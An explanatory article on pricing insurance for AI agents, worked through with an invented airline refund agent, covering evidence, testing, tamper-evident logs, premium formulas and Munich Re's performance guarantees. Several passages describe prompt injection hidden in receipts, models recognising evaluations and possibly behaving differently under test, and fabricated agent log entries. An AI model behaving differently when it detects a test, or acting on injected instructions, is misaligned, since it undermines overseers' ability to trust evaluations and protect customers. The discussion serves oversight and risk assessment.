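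Insurers have begun to consider how companies govern their use of AI. Beazley makes its questions about AI governance a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues want the industry to go beyond "good-faith, annual questionnaires", but they still advise underwriters to ask about a company's safeguards, its governance and how well its staff understand AI. Panos Leledakis, a member of an American association of insurance advisers, told Andrews that insurers were also looking at access controls and staff training. He could not confirm that governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion, and called the trend "directional rather than formalized". Cyber insurers have asked similar questions for longer and can compare the answers with claims.

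Nearly every applicant will say yes when asked whether it has an AI governance policy, so the answer does little to help an underwriter tell applicants apart. The underwriter learns more by asking who can switch off the AI refund agent at three in the morning and when they last did it, because that calls for a name and a date, and the underwriter can phone the person named. Certification against a management-system standard, for which an outside body checks a company's procedures, may provide firmer evidence of the same kind.

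Governance matters most in directors' and officers' insurance, where minutes showing that the board discussed the agent's error rate are directly relevant to the risk. Those minutes are much less useful for estimating how many refunds will go to the wrong card.

### Commitments an underwriter can price

The large AI companies' frameworks contain a type of promise that insurers could adopt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it an "if-then commitment", in which the company takes a stated action if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered their early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a threshold had been crossed. An underwriter can price such a commitment only if it includes a threshold, a record of whether the company kept the commitment, and a consequence if the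 company did not.

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall whenever a competitor's did. The airline can do better by requiring a member of staff to approve every refund above $500 before the money is sent.

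An insurer needs the payment log to estimate how much that rule reduces losses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent proposes 2,000 refunds a year above $500, that 3% of them are wrong, that the average wrong refund is $900, and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. Without any review, the expected annual loss is $54,000. Under the same written policy, the expected loss falls to about $6,400 if the log shows that the airline's staff reviewed 98% of the large refunds, but only to $29,700 if it shows that they reviewed half.

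A fixed consequence for missed reviews limits how long a lapse can last. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, which left them free not to act. The airline could instead agree that if more than 2% of large refunds go unreviewed in any month, the payment system will block the agent from issuing large refunds until reviews resume. If the share reviewed then fell from 98% to 50%, the lapse would add about $1,900 to the expected loss before the block took effect. Without the block, a lapse that lasted all year would add about $23,300, and a cautious underwriter would have to charge for that possibility from the start.

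## What can an outsider inspect in an AI system?

An underwriter or auditor can ask to see several records, including the airline's payment log. The airline, the developer and the model provider each hold some of the others, few of which are relevant to more than one part of the price.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it helps to estimate | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
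| Settings and permissions | Airline and developer | Severity | The largest refund the agent can send without approval |
| Version and change records | Developer and provider | Whether older evidence still applies | The date on which the model changed |
| Test results | Developer or an outside tester | Frequency, and severity in the worst case | Wrong refunds per 1,000 test conversations |
| Incident and near-miss logs | Airline | Frequency and severity | A $4,000 refund that staff stopped just in time |
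| Override records | Airline | Frequency, and the quality of human review | The share of large refunds that staff reject |
| Traces | Airline and developer | How losses come about | Whether the agent looked up the booking before it paid |
| Provider telemetry | Model or cloud provider | Exposure | How often the agent used its refund tool in May |

### What the agent is able to do

An agent's settings determine which tools it can use, which data it can read and how much it can spend. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends working out the "maximum completed effect" of an agent, meaning the most serious outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. An underwriter estimating how severe a loss could be needs similar information.

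Staff must approve any refund over $500, but a refund agent that repeats a mistake could still send 1,000 refunds of $499 overnight and cost the airline $499,000. If the payment system also stops the agent once it has paid out $20,000 in a day, unapproved refunds can cost no more than that before somebody looks. Both limits belong in the payment system. Instructing the agent to stay under $500 is much weaker, because the agent may misread the instruction or a passenger may talk the agent out of following it. An inspector can check the $500 limit by asking the airline to try sending a $501 refund without approval.

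Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in any session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

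The refund agent reads messages from strangers, opens booking records and sends money, so it has all three abilities. Staff supervise only refunds above $500, so smaller ones break the rule unless something else checks them, such as ordinary software that confirms the flight was cancelled and pays only the card that bought the ticket. Trout and colleagues suggest asking the person in charge of AI risk to explain the rule, a test that takes a minute and is hard to fake.

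An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes and invent answers, as Meta acknowledges. Compliance therefore lowers the likely cost of an attack but is almost no evidence of how often the agent misreads the refund policy. The airline could also tighten the settings for the inspection and loosen them the next day. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that establishing what an agent did requires a record of the run, because a configuration shows only what it could do.

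### Whether it is still the same agent

Change records help an inspector see whether the model, the settings or the agent's instructions have changed since the last examination. An underwriter needs them to tell which test results and past losses relate to the agent that is running now, although the records alone don't show how often losses occur or how severe they are.

An inspector has reason to look for changes in an agent's tools as well as in its model. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write data. If the supplier of the airline's booking software added a rebooking function, the refund agent might be able to change passengers' flights, and no earlier test would have covered that. OpenAI advises companies to block new functions until someone has reviewed them.

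Zhao and colleagues recommend that each run record identify the model, the tool descriptions and the controls in force at the time, so that an auditor can compare them with the documentation. Official templates don't yet cover all of these items. Draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST, published in July 2026, covers how to document models and datasets but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no set place for a control such as the $500 approval rule. The airline's records may also be out of date, so it is useful to check them against those of the provider, which knows which model version answered the airline's requests.

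### Four questions a test can answer

Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technical test. A seller that advertises a "tested" agent may have run only one of them.

| Test | Question it answers | How a tester might apply it to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does this system compare with others? | Look up the underlying model's score on a public customer-service test |
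| Performance evaluation | How often does it fail in the work it will actually do? | Run 1,000 realistic refund conversations and count the wrong payments |
| Red teaming | How badly can someone make it fail? | Hide instructions in an uploaded receipt and try to collect another passenger's refund |
| Chaos testing | What happens when a part of it breaks? | Make the booking system return blank departure times and see whether the agent stops paying |

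Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but an underwriter can use them only for rough sorting, because two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates. The performance evaluation comes closest to providing a loss frequency. Red teaming helps establish how large a loss could get, but not how often losses will happen, because a tester who succeeds on the fortieth attempt still doesn't know how many passengers will try. Trout and colleagues want red teams to keep up the pressure over long conversations, because refusals that are firm at the first request often weaken by the tenth.

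Chaos testing means breaking a system on purpose, a practice from reliability engineering that Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered on their own systems. It matters most when several agents depend on one another. If one agent reads receipts and another issues payments, a tester can corrupt the first agent's output and see whether the second detects the error.

A company can make any of these results look better than they should. It might run five evaluations and show the insurer the best one, or test a version with stricter settings than the one passengers use. If it knows the test questions, it can also tune the agent to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests, as regulators already arrange for car emissions.

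### Why a good score can mislead

Test scores, like past claims, go out of date when the provider replaces the model. Some standards therefore require quarterly technical evaluations, according to Trout and colleagues. The airline could also rerun the same 1,000 conversations before it accepts any new model.

The test conversations may also be unrealistic. Engineers tend to write clear requests in one language, while a stranded passenger may write angrily in a mix of two languages and attach a blurred photo of a boarding pass. A test set drawn from the airline's past conversations would be closer to real use, though it would still miss new kinds of questions that passengers start asking later.

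Another difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's range did best. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or it might behave worse than in real use because it has concluded that its actions have no consequences.

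Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether they then act differently, and the evidence on that second question is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It also cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. At least one professional evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

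For a refund agent, this is probably a smaller worry than stale or unrealistic tests, because an agent can misread a fare rule whether or not it knows it is being tested. The airline can also check the test results against real payments. If the agent made errors in 1% of test conversations but 3% of real payments, the underwriter should use the 3%, whatever explains the difference.

An average score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. They reached 100% when one success in several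 tries was enough, so they had the ability but sometimes failed to use it. Another model, which could also solve nearly everything given several tries, was consistent less than 19% of the time.

These figures don't measure how often refund agents fail, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and tested single answers rather than agents at work. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which would matter more to an airline that accepts photographed receipts than to one that doesn't.

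An underwriter still needs to know how an agent's errors are distributed. Suppose one agent gets 3% of every kind of request wrong. Another mishandles every ticket bought partly with loyalty points, which make up 3% of requests, and gets everything else right. Both score 97%. If a promotion raises the share of such tickets to 20%, the first agent's error rate stays at 3% and the second's rises to 20%. A report that breaks the score down by type of request would show this difference before the promotion began.

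### What the agent has already done

Once the agent is in use, the airline's incident log provides direct evidence of how often errors occur and how severe they are. A log of near misses adds to this evidence, because errors that staff catch in time usually outnumber those that cost money. But the airline can log only errors that someone notices. A passenger who receives too little will complain, but one who receives too much may not, so the log probably undercounts the overpayments that the insurer would have to cover. Recalculating a few hundred randomly chosen refunds would give a better estimate of those overpayments.

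Override records show how often staff reject what the agent proposes, but a low count can mean either that the agent makes few errors or that reviewers miss many of them. In the earlier example, the agent proposed 2,000 large refunds a year, 3% of them wrong, and reviewers caught 90% of the errors they saw. If staff review everything, the log should contain about 54 overrides. Suppose it contains only 10. The agent may have improved and now make about 11 errors, of which reviewers miss one, or it may still make 60, of which inattentive reviewers miss 50. At $900 a refund, the uncaught errors cost about $900 in the first case and $45,000 in the second.

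The airline could settle this by adding 50 refunds it knows are wrong to the review queue and counting how many staff reject. Insurers have reason to ask for this test, because the broker Lockton has warned that human safeguards are becoming less effective as AI agents carry out transactions on their own, and that this could change underwriting and pricing (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

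A trace, the step-by-step record of a single task, can show why an error happened. It records whether the agent looked up the booking, which rule it retrieved, whether it asked for approval and what it paid. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that a pass or fail mark leaves out what an insurer cares about, including the value of whatever the agent could damage. Of the five features they used to score the risk in a trace, whether an action could be undone mattered most. A wrong entry in the booking system is usually easy to correct, but money sent to a stranger's card may be impossible to recover.

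### What the model provider can see

The provider's telemetry is attractive to insurers because the policyholder doesn't compile it. Trout and colleagues list what model and cloud providers might share: the volume of calls, the model version, whether the customer has switched off content filters, how often the provider blocks the customer's requests, and how often the customer's agents take high-impact actions such as payments. Summaries of the topics of an agent's answers could show that it has drifted from handling refunds into giving legal advice. Such sharing is mostly a proposal for now, though cyber insurers already get similar data on security settings through arrangements with cloud companies.

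Call volume measures exposure better than revenue does, but it can mislead. One refund may take six calls to the model, and if the developer adds a step in which the model checks its own work, the number of calls could double while the number of refunds stays the same. A jump in blocked requests can also mislead, since it could come from an attack or from a filter that has become too strict.

How much the provider sees also depends on who runs the agent. According to OpenAI, a company that runs an agent on its own infrastructure controls the software, credentials and access settings, and the provider processes only the data it receives. The provider would then have a record of the agent's request to send a refund, but not of whether the money left the bank. When the provider operates the whole platform, it holds more of the evidence, and the airline may need the provider's permission or help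 to show that evidence to an insurer.

### Can an outsider trust the log?

An airline that keeps its own log can alter it later. Engineers guard against this with a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system for AI agents, describes a typical one. Software calculates a short code, or hash, for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who later changes a refund from $4,000 to $400 breaks the chain from that entry on. Someone who controls the entire log could still recalculate every hash, so the airline should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider.

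A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers left out or fabricated 28 entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The same weakness remains when a company signs its log or prevents deletions, because the company still decides what goes in. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that records can also go wrong when the action a person approved differs from the one the agent carried out.

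An auditor needs a second record, not written by the agent, to check against the agent's log. For refunds, the auditor can use the card processor's records to look for payments missing from the log and log entries that match no payment. Approvals also need a separate record. If the agent's own chat window recorded that a supervisor clicked "yes", that shows only that someone using the supervisor's account clicked. Zhao and colleagues recommend a separate authorisation server that records the approval together with the exact recipient and content, which for a refund would be the card and the amount. Even that record can't show whether the supervisor read those details.

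The airline's claims are easier to disprove than to confirm. One $900 refund with no approval in a complete approval log shows that staff did not approve every large refund. To confirm that they did, the auditor needs a record that every payment must pass through. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for many uses. But Zhao and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

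### What companies prefer not to show

Many outside tests give the tester only black-box access, which means sending requests and reading the answers. The tester can pose as a passenger and discover that the agent pays for flights that left on time, but can't see whether the payment system has a daily limit, whether the agent in the test has the same settings as the one on the website, or whether staff follow the review procedure. Brundage and colleagues say that a short examination of this kind can catch glaring problems but would miss deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems and abilities that take skill to draw out. Deeper tests may require access to the model's internal workings, or to a version without safeguards to find out what happens if the safeguards fail.

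Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Model weights are valuable, and the refund agent's traces contain passengers' names, travel plans and complaints. Examiners can work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried running evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute inside protected hardware that keeps each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. *aiAuthZ* describes a log that protects personal data by erasing the private content of old entries while keeping proof of each decision and its outcome.

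Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove by technical means. An airline's near-miss log that helps an underwriter could help a passenger's lawyer even more if it shows that the airline already knew about a fault. Trout and colleagues report that companies and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit their liability, and that investigators' findings are kept secret so that they can't be used to prove negligence. They see evidence of this in cyber insurance and expect the same with AI.

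This distorts the evidence an underwriter receives. An airline with 40 recorded near misses may be safer than one with none, if the second told its staff not to record them. An underwriter who charges the first airline more would give it a reason to stop recording them too.

Good records also help a company get its insurance claims paid. When an agent causes a loss, the claims adjuster needs logs of its inputs, outputs and tool calls to establish what happened. Without them, the adjuster has little beyond the policyholder's account. That gives the airline a reason to keep thorough records of its own losses, such as refunds sent to the wrong card. This reason is weaker when a passenger sues, because the liability insurer pays if the passenger wins, and both the insurer and the airline may prefer that no log exists. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure and clarify who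 is liable, so that keeping quiet is no longer the safer choice.

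## How does a test result become a premium?

An underwriter with test results for the refund agent still has to turn them into a price in dollars. Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss, as it did for the houses. The three factors adjust it for the design of the AI system, the industry that uses it and accumulation risk. Dividing by one minus the margin raises the premium enough to leave the insurer its profit after it pays the expected claims. The table applies the formula to the airline, with invented figures.

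| Term | Where the number can come from | Figure for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The model provider's usage data, or revenue if nothing better exists | 200,000 conversations a year |
| Probability | A performance evaluation, and later the insurer's claims records | 3 failures in 5,000 tests; 0.5% of failures become claims |
| Severity | Past incidents, similar human mistakes, and red teaming for the worst case | $8,000 a claim |
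| System factor | Design features and safeguards | 0.9 |
| Sector factor | How costly errors tend to be in the industry | 1.5 |
| Accumulation factor | Disaster scenarios and judgement | 1.3 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's target | 35% |

Three failures in 5,000 tests is a rate of 0.06%, or 120 failures in 200,000 conversations. If 0.5% of those become claims, the insurer can expect 0.6 claims a year. At $8,000 each, the expected loss is $4,800. The three factors raise it to $8,424, and dividing by 0.65 gives a premium of $12,960.

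According to Trout and colleagues, severity is easier to estimate than probability because insurers can use data on losses that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Public databases of AI incidents are less useful because they rarely give dollar amounts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that large losses reach the press while companies write off many small ones. Once insured, those companies may claim for the small losses too. The insurer would then see more claims, and a lower average cost per claim, than it would expect from the news.

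### What the formula leaves out

The calculation has no term for the insurer's expenses, so a 35% margin is plausible only if it also covers commissions, taxes and salaries. Werner and Modlin's textbook method separates costs that rise with the premium, such as commissions, from fixed costs, which the actuary adds to the expected loss before dividing. If testing the refund agent costs the insurer $3,000, the premium rises from $12,960 to about $17,600.

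The formula also has no deductible, policy limit or separate charge for the capital an insurer needs in a bad year. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) includes all three in its simulation of how insurance affects companies' use of AI. Its premium consists of the expected loss, a charge for stress losses and a charge for expenses. The simulated insurer pays a set share of each loss above a deductible and up to a limit.

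Multiplying factors makes it easy to count the same thing twice. If the tester ran the 5,000 conversations with the agent's safeguards switched on, the count of three already reflects them, and a system factor of 0.9 for those safeguards would lower the airline's premium for them a second time. The sector factor has the same problem if the $8,000 came from claims against airlines. Trout and colleagues intend the system factor for features that are associated with higher or lower risk but whose effect on expected loss is hard to measure, so the adjustment should get smaller as testing improves.

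### How uncertain is a count of three?

If the tester ran another 5,000 conversations with the same agent, the count might be one or six instead of three. The usual 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8. At the upper end, the premium would nearly triple to about $38,000, and at the lower end it would fall to about $2,700.

A larger test narrows the range. Thirty failures in 50,000 conversations is the same rate, but the interval for a count of 30 runs only from about 20 to 43, which puts the premium between about $8,700 and $18,500. However, a person or reliable software has to check all 50,000 conversations for wrong payments, and few insurers would pay for that to price a $12,960 policy.

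An agent with no failures at all presents a different difficulty, because the formula would then give a premium of zero. An agent that fails at a rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 tests it gives a limit of 0.06%, the same as the rate measured in the agent that failed three times. A perfect score in 5,000 tests therefore can't rule out that the two agents are equally good. To bring the limit down to 0.006%, the tester would need 50,000 conversations without a failure.

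All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A tester could produce 5,000 conversations by rewording 50 situations a hundred times each. If the wording hardly affects what the agent does, the tester has in effect run 50 tests, and the rule of three gives a limit of 6%.

### From a failure to a claim

The example assumes that 0.5% of failures become claims. The premium depends as much on this rate as on the test result, but testing the agent can't measure it. Whether a wrong refund becomes a claim depends on whether anyone notices it, how the airline responds, whether a lawyer takes the case and how large the deductible is. If 2% of failures became claims, the premium would be $51,840, well above the premium calculated from the upper end of the sampling interval.

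The airline may have some evidence from before it used AI. If its clerks made 1,000 known refund errors and five led to claims, 0.5% is a reasonable starting point. But a rate based on five claims is also very uncertain, and passengers may be quicker to sue over a machine's mistake than a clerk's.

Dattani plays down this difficulty when he says that red teaming and other tests create "a massive pool of synthetic data" that insurers can feed into their pricing models. The tests produce synthetic failures, but insurers pay for actual claims, so they would also need to know how many people will attack. Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* makes a similar leap for privacy risk when it proposes simulating a large number of attacks and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur.

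In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that a measurable signal from the AI system would close the gap if it tracked how often losses occur, corresponded to what they cost and worked across a whole portfolio. He had not seen anyone demonstrate such a signal in public.

### Mixing tests with claims

Once the policy is running, the insurer starts to see real claims. It would be wrong to ignore them, and also wrong to abandon the test after one year. Actuaries take a weighted average, and call the weight on the claims their credibility, Z:

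new estimate = Z × observed claims per year + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

A common formula for the weight, named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, is Z = n ÷ (n + K), where n is the number of years of claims. K is the random variation in one customer's claims from year to year, divided by the variation in true claim rates among customers who look alike to the insurer. The earlier estimate counts for as much as K years of claims.

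For the airline, K is about 5, because a count of three has the same relative uncertainty whether the events are test failures or claims, and at 0.6 claims a year, three claims would take an average of five years. After one year, Z is 1/6. If there were no claims, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 a year and the premium to $10,800. If there were two, the estimate rises to 0.83 and the premium to $18,000. The discount for a year without claims is small because an agent with a true rate of 0.6 would have such a year 55% of the time.

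That value of K treats the 0.5% as certain. An insurer that doubts that figure should give the test less weight and the claims more. With K at 2, two claims in the first year would raise the premium to $23,040.

Werner and Modlin also describe an older rule that gives claims full weight only when there are enough of them. The threshold is often 1,082 claims, which puts the observed frequency within 5% of the true frequency nine times out of ten. The airline would need about 1,800 years to produce that many, so insurers have to pool similar customers instead. If an insurer covers 50 such agents, it expects 30 claims in a year. If it receives 60, either failures become claims about twice as often as it assumed or the tests were too easy. Either way, it can correct the price for everyone, including new applicants. Several years of such records would be the evidence that Proeve is looking for.

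Past claims are less useful for predicting future ones when the AI model has changed. An insurer can allow for this by counting a year of claims from the replaced model as half a year, for example. The insurer has to judge how much weight to give the older claims, which is easier if it has run the same test on both versions.

### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose the tester runs the 5,000 conversations with a safeguard switched off and finds 12 wrong payments, then reruns them with it switched on and finds three. The safeguard seems to cut failures by 75%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. A fall from five to three could easily be luck, so an insurer that gave a 40% discount for it might be lowering the premium for a safeguard that doesn't work.

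The insurer also has to ask how much of the time the safeguard will be on. If the airline disables it for a fifth of the year, the average rises to 4.8 failures per 5,000 conversations, and the reduction falls to 60%. The insurer should account for a daily cap on payments in the severity estimate instead.

Trout and colleagues want larger discounts for safeguards that hold by design than for those that only usually work. CaMeL, for example, is a defence against prompt injection that keeps the instructions controlling an agent separate from the data it reads, which guarantees protection against certain attacks. Other defences try to recognise malicious text, and an inventive enough attacker can get past them. The group also suggests a single score for AI agents that combines their safeguards, monitoring and stress-test results with the company's governance.

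No insurer seems to have published a schedule of discounts for AI safeguards. Trout and colleagues suggest aiming for price differences like those in cyber insurance, where excellent security earns a discount of up to 25%, and nuclear insurance, where premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports. Even a 25% discount may not save much on a small policy. On a premium of $12,960, it saves the airline $3,240 a year, so a safeguard that costs $10,000 would have to pay for itself mainly by preventing losses that the policy doesn't cover.

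Fixed costs weaken the incentive further. If the premium includes $3,000 for testing, a safeguard that halves the expected loss lowers the premium by only 37%, because the testing cost stays the same.

### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Munich Re's aiSure cover, which backs AI vendors' promises to their customers, is the longest-running attempt to price AI risk from measured performance. Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that the cover found few buyers at first, and that Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021 after business picked up.

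The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of this cover with Munich Re. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gives examples of such promises in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A company might promise that its property valuation model will come within 10% of the sale price, or that its fraud detector will identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Companies can also insure models they use themselves, such as a carmaker's quality-control system.

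To price the promise, the insurer needs historical data that compare the model's predictions with what happened. Munich Re first examines how the vendor built the model and keeps it up to date, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short of the promise. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by one of the company's underwriters, also describes stress tests and a check of how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The model's quality and stability together determine the premium.

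Suppose a fraud detector is guaranteed to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions and faces 10,000 of them a year, so it is allowed 200 misses. In the past it has missed 1.5%, or 150. If that rate holds, chance would typically move the count by about 12 either way and would almost never push it past 200. Stability therefore matters a great deal, because the insurer is charging mostly for the chance that the model gets worse, for instance because criminals change their methods. If the detector misses 320 transactions averaging $200 each, and the contract pays only for misses beyond the 200 allowed, the payout is 120 × $200, or $24,000.

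Some guarantees have no such allowance. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a guarantee of 100% accuracy for a system that detects faults in solar panels. Every missed fault breaks that guarantee, so the insurer has to charge for ordinary errors as well as for deterioration.

Munich Re's researchers have published methods for estimating how often a model will fail. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, start from a limit on acceptable error, which for a property valuation might be $10,000 either way. They take past cases that the model did not train on and compare its predictions with the true answers. In the simplest version, if k of n errors exceed the limit, the estimated failure rate is:

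(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With 40 excessive errors in 1,000 cases, the estimate is 4.1%. Singh and colleagues prove that the estimate is, on average, no lower than the true failure rate, but a single estimate can be too low. For no failures in 5,000 cases, the method gives 0.02%, a third of the limit from the rule of three, so a cautious insurer would still add a margin.

The method can also adjust for a change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. But the proof still requires each kind of case to lead to the same outcomes as before. If a pattern of card payments that used to be harmless becomes a sign of fraud, the estimate can be too low, and nothing in the old data will reveal it.

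An insurer can't rely on a model's own confidence scores to estimate how often it will be wrong. In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) note that classification models are often overconfident about their top answers. If a fraud model reports 98% confidence but is right 95% of the time, an insurer using the reported figure would expect two errors per hundred cases and get five.

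### What the guarantees cover

Most of the contracts listed in Munich Re's *aiSure* concern predictions that can later be checked against what happened. Barker values luxury assets offered as loan collateral and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. FUGU screens online purchases for fraud, SeismicAI gives early warning of earthquakes, and Growers Edge backs crop plans for farmers.

MKIII, which screens borrowers for credit unions, shows how hard it can be to define an error. Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?* reports that the cover pays when borrowers default more often than predicted because the tool made mistakes, not because of interest rates or the wider economy. But Munich Re includes "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes it covers. A recession also changes borrower behavior, so the parties need an agreed way to separate covered losses from excluded ones. They could,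 for example, compare defaults with those on similar loans that MKIII did not screen.

Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent errors that each cost little. A fraud detector produces thousands of outcomes a year, the cost of each is known from the transaction, and the vendor has already promised what it will pay. An insurer of open-ended liability has to guess whether people will sue, what a court will decide and how much it will award. For discrimination, the insurer and vendor can agree on a measure of fairness, but Munich Re acknowledges that a court could still find a model that meets it discriminatory, because statistical measures of fairness don't match the legal definitions.

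Munich Re has nevertheless moved towards liability cover. In the white paper, it called copyright risk especially hard to evaluate while the law was unsettled, and hoped to extend its performance cover to full liability over time. It now offers a policy that pays legal costs when AI output is too similar to a protected work. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI insurance, so more of insurers' AI business would be harder to price.

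### Can a changing score trigger a payment?

Proeve argues that AI test scores are a poor trigger for insurance payments. Some policies pay when a weather station records a certain wind speed, which both sides can verify. But two evaluators can measure different hallucination rates in the same product if they ask different questions, and the rate can change when the model is updated or put to a new business use. Insurers such as Armilla and AIUC also evaluate the systems they cover, so their data are not independent. Proeve quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that, for underwriting, current evaluation methods "are not fit for that purpose".

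The objection matters less for setting a price. A second evaluator might read the same 5,000 conversations and count 30 failures by also counting correct refunds with a muddled explanation. The failure rate would be ten times higher, but if muddled explanations never lead to claims, the share of failures that become claims would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the insurer would still expect 0.6 claims a year. The insurer can use either definition of failure as long as it applies the same one to every applicant and estimates the share of failures that become claims under that definition. That estimate requires claims data, which most AI insurers don't yet have.

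This kind of adjustment isn't possible with a trigger, because whether the customer gets paid depends only on how the trigger is defined. An insurer that does its own grading of the model would also gain from grading strictly before the sale and leniently after a loss.

The insurers write the threshold into the policy and use real outcomes to check whether the model meets it. Bertram says the parties monitor performance with existing data that compare predictions with what happened. If a model predicts house prices, for example, the sale price is the same whoever evaluates the model. Reinsurance News reports that Munich Re and Mosaic say this lets them settle claims quickly, without long investigations. Bertram says the product already has claims experience, but there seem to be no public figures for its claims or loss ratio.

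This works well for fraud and property prices. Text is harder to evaluate because there may be no single correct answer, and people can disagree about whether a statement was misleading. Munich Re therefore wants each evaluation of a generative model to cover one specified task, with clear limits on what users may ask, an agreed definition of a false or harmful answer, and tests that represent the whole range of inputs. The policy pays out only if performance falls below the agreed threshold and there is damage.

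The refund agent could meet those conditions for part of its work. The booking record and fare rules show whether a refund was correct, so the developer could promise that no more than 0.1% of refunds would be wrong. But the $500 approval rule might limit what the guarantee covers. iTOO, which sells aiSure in South Africa, says in IT-Online's *iTOO partners with Munich Re on AI performance insurance* (2026) that the product covers decisions AI makes alone, and that errors in output a person reviews fall under professional indemnity. If that applies here, a wrong $400 refund would count towards the guarantee, but a wrong $4,000 refund that a supervisor approved would not. Advice to stranded passengers would be even harder to include, because no record shows whether it was good.

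A change of model is a problem even when the trigger is well defined. Munich Re reserves the right to pause the guarantee, change the threshold or charge more if the model deteriorates or is expected to. These options keep the insurer's risk steady by passing some of it back to the customer. If the provider replaced the refund agent's model in June and the insurer paused the guarantee until it had new test results, the airline would have no cover during the weeks when nobody yet knew how well the new model worked.

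## Can records of what a system did set its price?

An insurer can also price coverage for a system from records of its real work, which avoids the problem of tests that don't resemble actual use. Car insurers have gone furthest with this because they can count both the miles that software drives and the claims that follow. Researchers have proposed pricing coverage for AI agents in a similar way, from traces of their tasks, but have had to use invented claims data.

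### Claims against driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re wrote two studies of the liability claims that other people had made against Waymo for property damage and injuries. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) explains that the two companies used these claims as a proxy for collisions that were Waymo's fault. Insurance Journal reported in September 2023 that, for the first study, Swiss Re built a baseline for human drivers from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles between 2016 and 2021, adjusted for mileage and ZIP code.

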